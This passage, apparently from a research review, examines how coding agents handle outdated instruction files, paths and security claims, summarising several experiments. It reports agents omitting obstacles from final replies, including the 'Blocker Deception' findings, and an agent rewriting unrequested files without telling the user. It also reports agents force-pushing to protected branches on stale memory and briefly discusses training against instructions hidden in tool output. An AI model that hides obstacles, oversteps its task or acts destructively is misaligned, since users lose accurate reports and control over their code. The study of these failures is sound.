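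But other explanations lead to the same two predictions. The agent may follow the file because it states a rule in words, while the code only contains examples from which the agent would have to infer one. Or the agent may assume that the file records the team's latest decision and that the code hasn't been updated yet, which is reasonable when every module breaks the same rule. In either case, the agent could notice the conflict, follow the file, and change its behavior when the user told it to prefer the code. The file arrived as an instruction and the code as tool output in all 320 runs, so the experiment never varied the rank that is supposed to cause the effect.

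Mohammadi and colleagues came closer to varying it, apparently without meaning to. STYLE.md isn't one of the names that harnesses normally load, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool. It would then have had the same rank as the code, yet the agents followed it every time. This seems to count against the rank explanation. However, the tasks in at least some of the trials told the agent to reread the standard. (The researchers discovered this when they removed STYLE.md for the condition without a standard and found that the tasks still referred to it. They corrected the tasks and repeated those trials.)

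When a user tells an agent to consult a document, that document may gain some of the user's authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models follow the hierarchy, distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated by a higher-ranking instruction. For instance, a system prompt can tell an assistant to obey a permission checker, and the assistant then obeys the checker's output even though it arrives through a tool. STYLE.md may have been in a similar position, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading made the difference.

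It is also unclear whether the hierarchy applies to this kind of conflict, because it is meant to decide between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its version, the Chain of Command, that way. So does *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset for training models to respect the ranking. A line of code such as `logger.info("order received")` is evidence of how the project reports messages, not an instruction to the agent. Training a model to disregard commands hidden in tool output could also make it give less weight to evidence from tools, but neither experiment tests that.

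Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on the training dataset and raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. To test whether rank is the cause, someone could run the model on the 40 projects before and after this training. If it is, the model should follow stale files more often afterwards.

Rank had a weaker effect in experiments that did vary how an instruction arrives. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) conflicting one-line instructions and changed only how each line reached the model. When a user's line conflicted with a line in a tool result, and the model followed one of them, it followed the user's line about 53% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between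 system prompts and users. Some favored the system prompt, some the user, and for others the channel made no difference.

These models may have had less training in the hierarchy than Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, so the results don't refute the rank explanation. The tool results in Laddha and colleagues' study also contained explicit instructions, such as a rule for naming fields, whereas the tool output in the 40 projects was ordinary code. Users' instructions had only a modest advantage when both sides were explicit, but agents followed the file nine times out of ten when only the file was explicit. This hints that explicit wording matters at least as much as rank, though the models and tasks were too different to support more than a hint.

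Xu and Wu also cite Harness-IF to support their explanation. In a side experiment with nine older models, Huang and colleagues found that project files ranked level with system prompts and users' instructions, and ahead of tool descriptions. But a tool description explains how to use a tool, and the model has it before it calls anything. An agent sees the code through the output that tools return, and the finding is only weak evidence about how that output ranks.

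The researchers could test this directly by keeping the rule's wording the same but moving it from AGENTS.md to an ordinary document that the agent finds without being told about it. They could also paste the existing code into the user's message. If agents still followed the written rule in both cases, the rank of the source could not be the main cause. Teams could use the result to decide whether to move descriptions of the code out of AGENTS.md. The move would make agents more likely to weigh those descriptions against what they find if rank is the cause, but would change little if explicit wording is.

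### Outdated code next to current code

The outcome is very different when neither source is an instruction. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that search a project for relevant code and add it to the prompt. A tool that searches an old copy of the project may return code that the team has since changed.

The researchers collected 17 cases from five Python libraries in which a function's arguments had changed. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and gpt-4.1-mini, to complete code that had to call the function. In one case, the function `chop_cells` had gone from two arguments to three, and a model that saw only the old version wrote a call with two. The researchers did not tell the models which snippets were current.

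| Snippets in the prompt | Obsolete calls, Qwen | Obsolete calls, gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old version only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Both versions | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| None | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

With no snippet, each model made no obsolete calls but got only one of the 17 right. Adding the current version next to the old one cut obsolete calls by 65 percentage points for Qwen and 47 for gpt-4.1-mini, and the order of the two snippets did not affect the totals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites this as its only published evidence for checking that retrieved code is up to date, and warns that 17 examples of one kind of change don't show how large the effect is in general.

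When both versions were code, the current one usually prevailed. In the 40 Python projects, the agents could also see current code but seldom followed it. This contrast fits the rank explanation, because the two snippets had equal standing, but it fits the other explanations equally well, because neither snippet stated a rule or looked like a team decision.

The models also had a stronger reason to get the call right, because a call with the wrong number of arguments usually fails, while `print()` still works in a project that uses logging. Most of the obsolete calls (22 of 28) left out a newly added argument, so a model that saw both versions could have done well just by choosing the longer one, without knowing which was current.

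In earlier pilot tests, Weng and colleagues named the intended library or function in the task. Strong models then followed the task and treated conflicting snippets as advice. Following the explicit statement led to the right code in those tests because the statement was correct, whereas a stale line in AGENTS.md is explicit but wrong.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labeling every retrieved snippet with the version of the project it came from, and rejecting the snippet if the project has changed since. This would have removed the old snippets, but it would not catch a stale instruction file. The harness reads AGENTS.md from the same copy of the project as the code, so the file would pass the check even if it described the code as it was a year ago.

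### When the file is right and the code is old

When the file's convention was stale, the extra sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, an increase of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). No agent rewrote existing code, all tests passed, and the runs took slightly less time. The user adds the sentence only once for all projects, and nobody has to find the stale line first.

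Xu and Wu state that the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so following the code was always the right answer. This is a weakness of the study, because a project looks exactly the same when its team has just decided to change a convention. Every module still uses the old convention, and the file requires the new one. The study did not include such a migration.

Target rules are common enough for this to matter. In the Go project with 107 forbidden imports of `encoding/json`, an agent with the extra sentence would have good reason to add another. Once a migration was about half done, the agent could no longer tell clearly from the sentence which convention to follow, because the existing code would follow two.

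Whether the file or the code is more often right depends on the kind of line. If a path in the file doesn't exist, the code is almost always the better guide. But in Ghimire and Damian's survey, the code violated far more dependency rules from the start than it began violating later, so when such a rule and the code disagree, the rule is much more likely to be a goal or a mistake than to be out of date. There is no similar count for conventions such as logging or error handling.

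Claude Code originally wrote new code in the style that the file required, left the old code alone and reported the difference, which is close to ideal for a team in the middle of a migration. Codex CLI's rewrites would be harder to defend even then, because a user who requests one feature rarely wants nine other files changed as well, especially without being told.

Xu and Wu suggest that the makers of coding agents put the rule in the system prompt, so that users get it automatically. More users would benefit, but this would also affect teams that are in the middle of a migration and don't know the rule exists. Users who add the rule themselves can remove it for a project where the code, rather than the file, needs to change.

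They also propose that model makers train models to tell rules from descriptions and to check the descriptions against the code. That would be hard with a line such as "Use `print()` for progress messages", because the code would look the same whether the line described an old habit or stated a new policy.

A narrower sentence might avoid some of the harm. This version is invented, and nobody has tested it:

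```
If the documentation and the existing code use different
conventions, follow the code, unless the documentation says
that the team is replacing the old convention. List each
disagreement in your final reply.
```

It would work only if teams labeled their targets, and few do. The instruction to list disagreements could help, because each report gives the team a chance to correct the line or mark it as a target. Teams can't rely on agents to report conflicts unprompted. Codex CLI did so in 2 of 80 runs, and the models that Laddha and colleagues tested mentioned a conflict in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one side.

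The experiment tested the two halves of the sentence only together. Claude Code's behavior shows that an agent can notice and report a conflict without following the code. For Codex CLI, an instruction to report conflicts might have been enough to prevent the rewrites, even without a rule about which source to follow. This would be worth testing, because asking for a report does no harm during a migration.

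The position of the sentence may matter too. The user-level file comes before the project's file in the same message. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in the same message, their models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time. The extra sentence doesn't contradict the project file in quite the same way, since it says which source to prefer, but it still may not work as well if a team adds it to the end of its AGENTS.md.

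An agent can follow existing code only if it has read some. In a project with three to eight modules, it can easily open most of them. In a large repository, it may write a new module without opening one that shows the current convention, and then it would neither notice the disagreement nor have an example to follow. The figures of 79 conflicts reported in 80 runs and 91.4% of choices following the code would therefore probably be lower in a large project.

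## Experiments with outdated commands, locations and procedures

An agent that follows an outdated convention usually writes working code and sees no error message. If it follows an outdated path, it finds nothing and has to look elsewhere. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three outdated lines from instruction files in 732 runs, and the agents fixed the bug in 724 of them. Whether the line was wrong, corrected or deleted hardly affected their success, but it did affect how they worked. In one project, they ran a test command that tested nothing, and the shell reported success. They told the user about the outdated path in only a minority of the runs where they used it, and they never corrected the instruction file.

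### Three lines from real projects

The researchers wanted lines that maintainers had written correctly and that a later code change had made wrong. They sampled public projects, and a script listed every path in the instruction files that had once existed and no longer did. Two coding agents, Claude and Codex, then checked whether each line still presented the path as current. The code also had to have moved rather than disappeared, because otherwise there would be no correct version of the line to compare. Three lines met all the requirements:

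| Project | Content of the line | What changed | Later edits that left the line as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, which analyzes Python programs | Run one group of tests with `pytest tests/ifds` | The tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026 | 2 |
| cog, which packages machine-learning models | The predictor interface is in `python/cog/base_predictor.py` | The code moved to `predictor.py` in February 2026 | 13 |
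| aghub, a Rust project | To add a component, create a file in `crates/core/src/agents/` | The folder moved to a separate package in March 2026 | 4 |

At aghub, a second instruction file already gave the new location, so the project's own files disagreed.

In each of the 22 tasks, the agent had to fix a bug that the project's own tests detect. Most were small bugs that the researchers had planted. Half of the bug reports named the broken function, and half described the problem only broadly. Each task had three versions, one with the stale line, one with its path corrected, and one with the line removed. The code and the bug report were the same in all three. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did every version five to seven times in Claude Code. The prompt contained only the bug report, so the stale line reached the model only because Claude Code loads the instruction file in every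 session.

The tasks differed in how much they involved the outdated line. Every fix in pyflow had to pass the tests that the stale command is supposed to run. In aghub, the bugs were in the code that had moved out of the old folder. The cog tasks served as a contrast, since their bugs were close to the predictor interface and an agent could fix them without looking up where the interface was.

### A test command that tests nothing

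The planted bug in the pyflow example of documentation debt was a reversed condition, which made one test fail. With the stale command in its instructions, Sonnet made six tool calls:

1. It searched the code for the source of the problem.
2. It read the relevant file.
3. It corrected the condition, which fixed the bug.
4. It ran the documented command, `pytest tests/ifds`, and piped the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last lines of a text. The folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests.
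5. It tried again to run the tests, without managing to verify the fix.
6. It made a third attempt, and this time the tests confirmed the fix.

The fourth call failed, but the shell (the program that executes typed commands) reported success. Every command returns an exit code when it finishes, and zero means success. Pytest returned an error code because it found no tests, but its output was piped to `tail`, and by default the shell passes on only the exit code of the last command in a pipe. `tail` had succeeded, so the shell returned zero. The agent could still learn from the printed text that no tests had run.

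In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the stale line, at least one call on the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. Every agent that ran the command piped its output through `tail` or the similar program `head`. In 16 of the 38 runs in which Haiku used the old path, it made the failure even harder to see by adding `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages.

In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the finished fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command. These 19 are probably the runs in which the bug report named the function, because in those runs Sonnet went straight to the fix and didn't use the command until it checked the result. When the report was broad, Sonnet ran the command earlier, while trying to reproduce the bug.

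The empty checks did little damage here. Sonnet later ran real tests in all 40 runs, and Haiku did so in 36 of the 38 runs where it had used the old path. In the remaining two of those 38, no later call ran any tests. An agent that relied on the exit code could hand over an untested fix, and the user could not easily tell. Studies of agent behavior that count every test command as a check would also wrongly credit the agent with verifying its fix at the fourth call.

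Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest two simple precautions but tested neither. Harnesses could turn on a shell setting called `pipefail`, which makes the whole line fail if any command in it fails, though an agent can still hide an error in other ways. Agents could also treat "no tests ran" as a failure. The missing folder in aghub was easier to notice, and Claude Code marked an error in 33 of the 55 runs that used it.

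### When a stale line matters

Agents followed the three lines at very different rates. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent ran, read or wrote something at the old path:

| | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| cog, code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| aghub, procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

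In the experiments on conventions, by contrast, agents followed the file almost regardless of the task. A convention about how to store money applies whenever the agent writes code that stores money, whereas a path matters only if the task leads the agent to look for what the path points to.

Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent needed the test command. In aghub, the wording of the bug report affected how often agents used the old folder. When the report mentioned only a fault in the "agent descriptor" code, the stale line seemed to give that code's location, and Haiku used the old folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the report named the broken function, Haiku usually searched for the name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs.

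Sonnet still used it in 12 of 20, although the report also gave the function's current module. The stale line therefore sometimes prevailed over better information in the task itself. (The count for Sonnet in aghub depends on a late correction. The researchers found that their program missed some relative paths, and fixing it changed the result for 19 runs.)

No cog task required the agent to look up the predictor interface. The reports that named a function also named its file, and when a report was broad, the agents found the faulty file within two calls by listing the folder or running the tests. The 0 of 84 result shows that a stale line doesn't distract agents whose task doesn't involve it, even when they are working in nearby code, but it doesn't show that outdated code locations are harmless. An agent asked to change the predictor interface might well have started with the wrong file.

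When agents used an old path, they almost never said where it came from. They mentioned the instruction file beforehand in 2 of the 133 runs and never opened it, because its text was already in the prompt. Sonnet copied the whole pyflow command in 35 of 40 runs. Someone reading these transcripts would see an agent try a folder that doesn't exist and might well conclude that the model invented it.

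Mehtiyev and colleagues advise maintainers with little time to check the test commands first, because most tasks use them. The advice is sensible, but three lines are too few to establish it as a rule.

### The cost of a detour

The stale lines had no detectable effect on whether agents fixed the bug. They fixed it in 242 of 244 runs with the stale line, 240 with the corrected line and 242 with no line. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced the same patch, character for character, so a reviewer could not have told from the patch alone which runs had the stale command.

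The number of tool calls shows a difference in one case. These are medians for each task, averaged over a project's tasks:

| | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, Sonnet | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| pyflow, Haiku | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| cog, Sonnet | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| cog, Haiku | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| aghub, Sonnet | 7.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| aghub, Haiku | 12.4 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

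Sonnet needed two more calls (about a third more) with the stale test command than with the correct one. Runs with the stale command took longer in seven of the eight tasks. They also used more tokens (195,000 against 152,000), but that difference was not significant.

The result for calls is exploratory because the researchers had not specified the comparison in advance. Its 95% interval excludes zero, but not after correction for the number of comparisons they made. Chance could therefore account for part of the result, but probably not all of it, because the extra calls appear in the transcripts. They are mostly the documented command, which runs no tests, and the further attempts that follow.

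Haiku used fewer calls with the stale command than with the correct one, but its runs on the same task varied too widely for this difference to mean much. The estimates for pyflow range from 18 fewer calls to 9 more. Haiku followed the stale command almost as often as Sonnet did, so the command may have led to extra calls that are hard to detect amid this variation.

In aghub, the number of calls the stale line added seems to depend on how specific the bug report was. With a broad report, the line added 2.25 calls per task for Haiku and 2.0 for Sonnet. With a report that named the function, it added none for Haiku and 0.25 for Sonnet, even though Sonnet still looked in the old folder in most of those runs. A detour evidently adds few calls if the agent already has another way to find the code. These comparisons are also exploratory, and each is based on only four tasks.

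### How the interest adds up

In the debt metaphor, the extra calls are the interest on a stale line, and each session that uses the line adds to it:

interest = sessions × share of sessions that use the line × extra calls per use

Mehtiyev and colleagues measured only the last of these quantities. The others have to be assumed, so the following example is invented. The online shop's AGENTS.md has the line "Run the invoice tests with `pytest tests/invoices`". Suppose the team moves that folder and leaves the line unchanged for 60 days. This is realistic, since half of the stale paths left at the end of Ghimire and Damian's survey had been wrong for at least 59 days. Suppose also that the team starts six agent sessions a day, that a quarter of them involve invoices, and that each of those needs two extra calls, as Sonnet did in pyflow.

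The total is 360 × 0.25 × 2 = 180 extra calls. Sonnet used 5.8 calls per fix with the correct pyflow command, so this is about as many calls as 31 complete bug fixes. If Sonnet's token difference is real, the 90 affected sessions also use about 3.9 million extra tokens, although much of that is text the model rereads at every call, which providers usually charge for at a lower rate. If the agent's first check is empty as often as Sonnet's was, about 43 sessions have an empty first check.

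The result depends heavily on how many sessions use the line:

| Invented case | Share of sessions | Sessions affected | Extra calls in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that tests the whole project | 90% | 324 | 648 |
| Command that tests the invoices | 25% | 90 | 180 |
| Location of a rarely opened folder | 1% | about 4 | about 7 |

Repairing the line would probably take fewer calls than even the smallest total. An agent that has just worked around a wrong path already knows the right one, so correcting the line takes perhaps one more call. If each later use of the wrong line would add two calls, the repair saves more calls than it took the next time a session needs the line. For Haiku, which showed no measurable increase in calls in pyflow, the saving could be anywhere from nothing to much more than this.

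### Recovery without repair

Agents usually recovered from a wrong path. In 130 of the 133 runs that used one, they went on to run the tests elsewhere or to work in the current folder, which took a median of two calls. In 98 of those 130 runs they searched the repository to find the new location, and in the other 32 they went there directly.

They were much less reliable at telling the user. Only 21 of the 133 final replies identified the outdated path:

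| | Runs that used the old path | Found the right place | Told the user | Proposed or made a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, Haiku | 38 | 36 | 3 | 0 |
| pyflow, Sonnet | 40 | 40 | 17 | 0 |
| aghub, Haiku | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| aghub, Sonnet | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet's 17 reports of the stale command all came from the 20 runs in which the bug report named the function. In those runs, it usually came across the command near the end of the session, while checking its fix. In the 20 runs with a broad bug report, it came across the command early, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it in the final reply. One possible reason is that the final reply explains how the agent checked its work, so a problem with the check fits there more naturally than a problem from an earlier stage. The study can't confirm this, because the broad and specific bug reports described different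 bugs.

In aghub, Haiku often remarked while working that the folders differed from CLAUDE.md, but only one of its final replies reported the mismatch. In 22 of its 120 runs there, the final reply pointed out other outdated parts of the file, often adding that Haiku had left them alone because they were unrelated to the bug.

No agent edited an instruction file in the 732 runs, and no final reply proposed correcting the stale line. The line therefore stays in place, and people have less reason to look for it when agents work around it well. People who edited the files for other purposes also missed the stale lines, as the 13 later edits to cog's file show.

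Models from other companies also fail to mention obstacles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November 2026, did worse than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests of whether a model mentions what blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on the problem titled "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models otherwise perform much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The omission is more serious in OpenAI's tests than in pyflow, where the agents nearly always delivered a correct fix. If a model doesn't mention that an obstacle blocked its work, the user may believe the work is complete.

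OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. This fits Xu and Wu's experiment, in which Codex CLI seldom reported a conflict between file and code unless the user's instructions asked it to. A team could probably get more reports of stale paths by adding a line such as "If a path or command in this file does not work, say so in your final reply and suggest the corrected line." This line is an invented example, and Mehtiyev and colleagues did not test any such request.

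### Correcting the line or deleting it

A maintainer who finds a stale line can correct it or delete it. No agent with a corrected line used an old path. Deleting the line was less reliable. In pyflow, an agent still tried the old test folder in one of 80 runs. In aghub, agents used the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, even though no file mentioned it. In all 20, the agent had been given a broad bug report. The agents guessed that the core package would contain a folder named `agents`, which was reasonable and had once been correct.

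Deleting the pyflow command also saved Sonnet no work. Without the command, it needed 7.8 calls, the same as with the stale one, because it had to find out for itself how to run the tests, which it always did. With the correct command, it needed 5.8. This is some evidence against the advice to delete everything an agent could discover by reading the code.

Sonnet made the same number of calls whether the command was missing or wrong, so by that measure a team loses nothing by writing down a command that may later go stale. While the command is correct, it saves two calls per session. However, the stale command also led to the empty checks, a risk that the number of calls doesn't reflect.

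The aghub results give less support for correcting the line. With both models combined, agents used 8.9 calls when the line was removed and 9.6 with either the stale or the corrected version. The difference is too small and uncertain to show that deleting the line reduces calls, but correcting it did not visibly reduce them either. A team could reasonably delete such a line, especially if it expects the folder to move again.

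A wrong path does less harm than a wrong convention, because the agent finds that nothing is there and the error seldom ends up in the finished code. It is also easier to correct, because nobody has to decide whether the instruction file or the code is right, and a program can flag missing paths when the harness loads the file. The study did not measure how much work it takes to correct either kind of error.

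### How far the results apply

Three stale lines are too few to separate the effect of the kind of line from the effects of the project and the tasks. Agents may have followed the pyflow line so often because it was a command, or because every task needed the tests. A stale test command might have less effect in a project with several other ways to run the tests. Repeating the tasks hundreds of times makes the figures for these three lines more precise, but provides little evidence about other lines.

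The rate of recovery is probably higher than it would be for wrong paths in general, because the researchers chose only code that had moved and still existed elsewhere. In Ghimire and Damian's survey, only about a third of the wrong paths had a file of the same name elsewhere in the repository. An agent looking for a module that never existed could search for much longer, or create the module itself.

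Both models come from Anthropic and ran in Claude Code at a medium effort setting. Codex CLI handled conflicts over conventions quite differently from Claude Code, so it could also respond differently to a missing folder.

The bugs were also small, and the projects already had tests that detected them. Two extra calls are a third of the calls in a fix that takes six, but would be a tiny share of a task that takes several hundred. An empty test run might matter more in a longer task, where the first attempt at a fix is less likely to be right.

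The agents failed to repair the file partly because the prompt asked for a bug fix, and a user who wants one may not welcome changes to AGENTS.md in the same patch. That makes leaving the file alone defensible. Their failure to mention the problem in the final reply is harder to defend, since a sentence there would have left the code unchanged and given the maintainer the chance to correct the line.

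## Outdated statements about security

A security statement such as "the gateway checks every login token" can become false without any command failing, whereas an agent that follows an outdated path finds nothing there. An agent that relies on the false statement may leave out a check the code needs. No published study seems to have measured how often the security statements in instruction files are wrong. Indirect evidence suggests that language models tend to accept claims that code is safe and to investigate claims that it is unsafe, though models differ widely.

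### How often the files mention security

Security is one of the rarer subjects in instruction files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports security content in 14.8% of 332 files that two inspectors labeled by hand, compared with 75.9% for testing and 68.1% for architecture. In a later sample of 3,387 files, Shanto and colleagues found security content in 36.3% of AGENTS.md files, 32.0% of Copilot's files, 29.9% of CLAUDE.md files and 21.5% of Cursor's. The average of these four rates, 29.9%, was the third lowest of 16 topics. Shanto's team labeled each file section by section, which may pick up short passages that a label for the whole file would miss.

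Teams rarely remove security sections from their instruction files. In the edit histories that Shanto and colleagues examined, developers added a heading on security or secrets (passwords and access keys) 116 times and deleted one 18 times.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to checking what these sections contain. Yan used a language model to pick out 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, then estimated how many Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control, such as a permission rule that blocks a command. The estimate was 4.4% by the strictest standard and about 16% by the loosest. The other rules depend on the model following them, unless the team has added its own check.

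That study compares rules with Claude Code's controls, not with the project's code, and it excludes text that only describes the current architecture or security mechanisms. An annotator read 50 of the files in full and recorded 135 passages as possible rules, and a second pass removed 40 of them as descriptions of this kind. Descriptions of security therefore seem fairly common in files that cover the subject at all. The true share could be higher, because the annotator was looking for rules and may not have recorded every description.

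Some sentences can be read as either a rule or a description of the code. One rule in the sample was that the backend "reads but never writes" a certain field. If a later change makes the backend write to that field, it breaks the rule and also makes the description false. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because a developer who writes a security rule there gets no feedback on whether anything enforces it. Developers also get no feedback when a description stops being true.

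*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) covers a related problem in agent skills, whose descriptions may leave out security-relevant things the code does. An outdated assurance does the opposite by describing a protection the code no longer has.

### Claims of safety and claims of danger

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models check a claim about code before they rely on it. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known vulnerability and the other with the fix, and asked models to judge whether each function was vulnerable. Along with the function, the model received notes from a program that analyzes code. The researchers varied only the notes:

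- With true notes, the model learned which conditions the function really guarantees and which it does not.
- With a false assurance, the notes on a vulnerable function cited a line that supposedly contained the missing check.
- With a false alarm, the notes on a fixed function reported that a check was missing when it was there.

A model could refute either kind of false note by reading the function. The table shows the share of functions that the first four models judged correctly:

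| Model | Vulnerable, true notes | Vulnerable, false assurance | Fixed, true notes | Fixed, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances misled deepseek-chat and probably deepseek-v4-pro, which judged only 29 vulnerable functions. False alarms misled none of the four models. They made deepseek-chat more accurate, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a replication with seven more models, false assurances significantly lowered vulnerability detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven models.

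The models' answers suggest a reason. In its replies, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to do nothing but check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was wrong, but it seldom looked. As the researchers put it, a claim that a check is present "ends the search". (Part of the gap may still be due to difficulty, since proving that a check is absent means reading everything, while one line can prove that it is there.)

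False assurances did not affect the model qwen-plus in the first experiment, but they lowered its vulnerability detection rate by 11 points on another set of functions. The prompt also told the models that the analysis was "exact for this function's code", which made trusting it more reasonable.

Less specific claims had a different effect. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code and told them that an automated analysis had marked it either SAFE or VULNERABLE. On C and C++ code, six models detected 4 to 41 points more vulnerabilities when the label was VULNERABLE, but they also raised more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose by 28 points and its false alarm rate by 32, so the label made it more likely to report a problem but no better at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones.

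GPT 5.2 showed the opposite effect, and its detection rate was 9 points lower when the label was VULNERABLE. Mistral Small 3 also detected fewer vulnerabilities with that label. The wording also affected the results. Compared with a neutral prompt, the label SAFE lowered Claude's detection rate by 12 points, while a statement that the code had passed its security checks lowered it by 2.

Misleading comments inside the code seem to have less influence. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) summarizes an experiment on eight models in which comments arguing that code was safe had no significant overall effect on detection, although they led to 28 misses. Liu and Gao describe the models as frontier models and say the benchmark had 100 samples, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

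This result is encouraging for code review, but it may not carry over to instruction files. A comment is part of the code under review, so the model has an obvious reason to doubt it, whereas the model receives AGENTS.md as an instruction from the user's side. None of these experiments put the same sentence in both places. A line in AGENTS.md about a login check is specific, like the notes in *Trusting the Tool*, but the code that would refute it is usually in another file, which probably makes the line harder to refute than any claim these models had to judge.

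### Writing code without seeing the safeguard

Agents also rely on such statements when they write code, because they often don't see the project's protections. For *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. In each task, the model had to rewrite code that had once been vulnerable, without being told that security mattered. The researchers tested the project's functions and then tried a known exploit on the result.

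Giving models related code from the project, chosen by the usual methods for finding relevant code, raised the share of working solutions by up to 8.2 points. The share that was also secure rose by at most 3.7 points, which was not a significant improvement. Security depended on whether the extra code contained the relevant safeguard. In one task, based on the image library libjpeg-turbo, the existing readers for other formats rejected images with a width of zero. GPT-5.4 included that check in its new GIF reader only when its context included one of the existing readers.

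Across the tasks, withholding a safeguard lowered the share of secure solutions by up to 8.1 percentage points. Adding one insecure example raised the share of solutions that worked but could be exploited by 6.3 points, even when the safeguard was still visible. Coding agents that searched the project found the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs.

These tasks tested existing code, not false statements about it. But nearly all the tasks on access control depended on a rule specific to the project, which a model can't know from general experience. If an agent hasn't seen how the project checks permissions, an instruction file may be its only information on the subject. A correct line could therefore be valuable, which is a reason not to delete every security statement as a precaution.

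### Acting on an outdated record

An outdated belief can also lead an agent to do something harmful directly. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, studied the records that agents keep from one task to the next. They illustrate the problem with an agent whose memory contains `branch_is_protected = false`. The team has since protected that branch, so nobody may overwrite its history. The agent trusts its record and force-pushes, which replaces the shared history with its own version. (If the hosting site enforces the protection, it will reject the push and the error will be obvious. If the protection is only a team policy, the push will succeed.)

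To measure the effect, the researchers gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol 150 tasks and changed a single record in its memory:

| Record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe actions but hardly helped the agent complete its tasks, because it then lacked information it needed. In a related comparison, reminding the agent to check the current state of the project also had limited benefit. The agent checked in 105 of 150 runs, and 15.3% of runs still included an unsafe action.

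The researchers' own tool did much better. Before the agent acts, the tool identifies which records the action depends on, checks them against the project or asks the developer, and saves any correction. With the wrong record in memory at the start, 93.3% of outcomes were correct and safe, and no run included an unsafe action. The corrections also carried over to later tasks. In sequences of four, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly, compared with 1.0% when the wrong record stayed in memory.

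These were short memory records, not lines in an instruction file, and the researchers chose records that mattered to the task, so the 42.7% does not estimate how often an ordinary session goes wrong. Peng and colleagues also found signs of the same problem in real use. In a sample of 100 recorded coding sessions, they identified 40 likely cases of an agent relying on old information after evidence appeared that it no longer applied.

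### An export route without a login check

The invented online shop shows how these effects could combine. Suppose its AGENTS.md contains this line:

```
Every `/api` route passes through the authentication middleware,
so handlers need not check the login themselves.
```

A route is an address that the web application responds to, and its handler is the function that produces the response. The middleware runs before the handler and rejects anyone who isn't logged in. The line was correct when the team wrote it, because they had registered all the `/api` routes in one group and attached the middleware to that group.

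Months later, a developer adds `/api/export/orders`, which downloads the shop's orders as a file, and registers it directly on the application instead of in the group. The address looks like the others, but requests to it bypass the login check, so anyone who knows the address can download the orders.

Now someone asks an agent to add a similar export for customers. Nobody has tested this case, so the following is inferred from the experiments. The agent would probably open the existing export, since it is the closest example, and copy how it is registered. The missing login check wouldn't look like a mistake, because AGENTS.md explains why handlers don't have one. The agent would conclude that the new route is protected, and the shop would have two exposed routes. If the agent happened to register the new route in the group instead, that route would be safe, but the old one would still be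 exposed.

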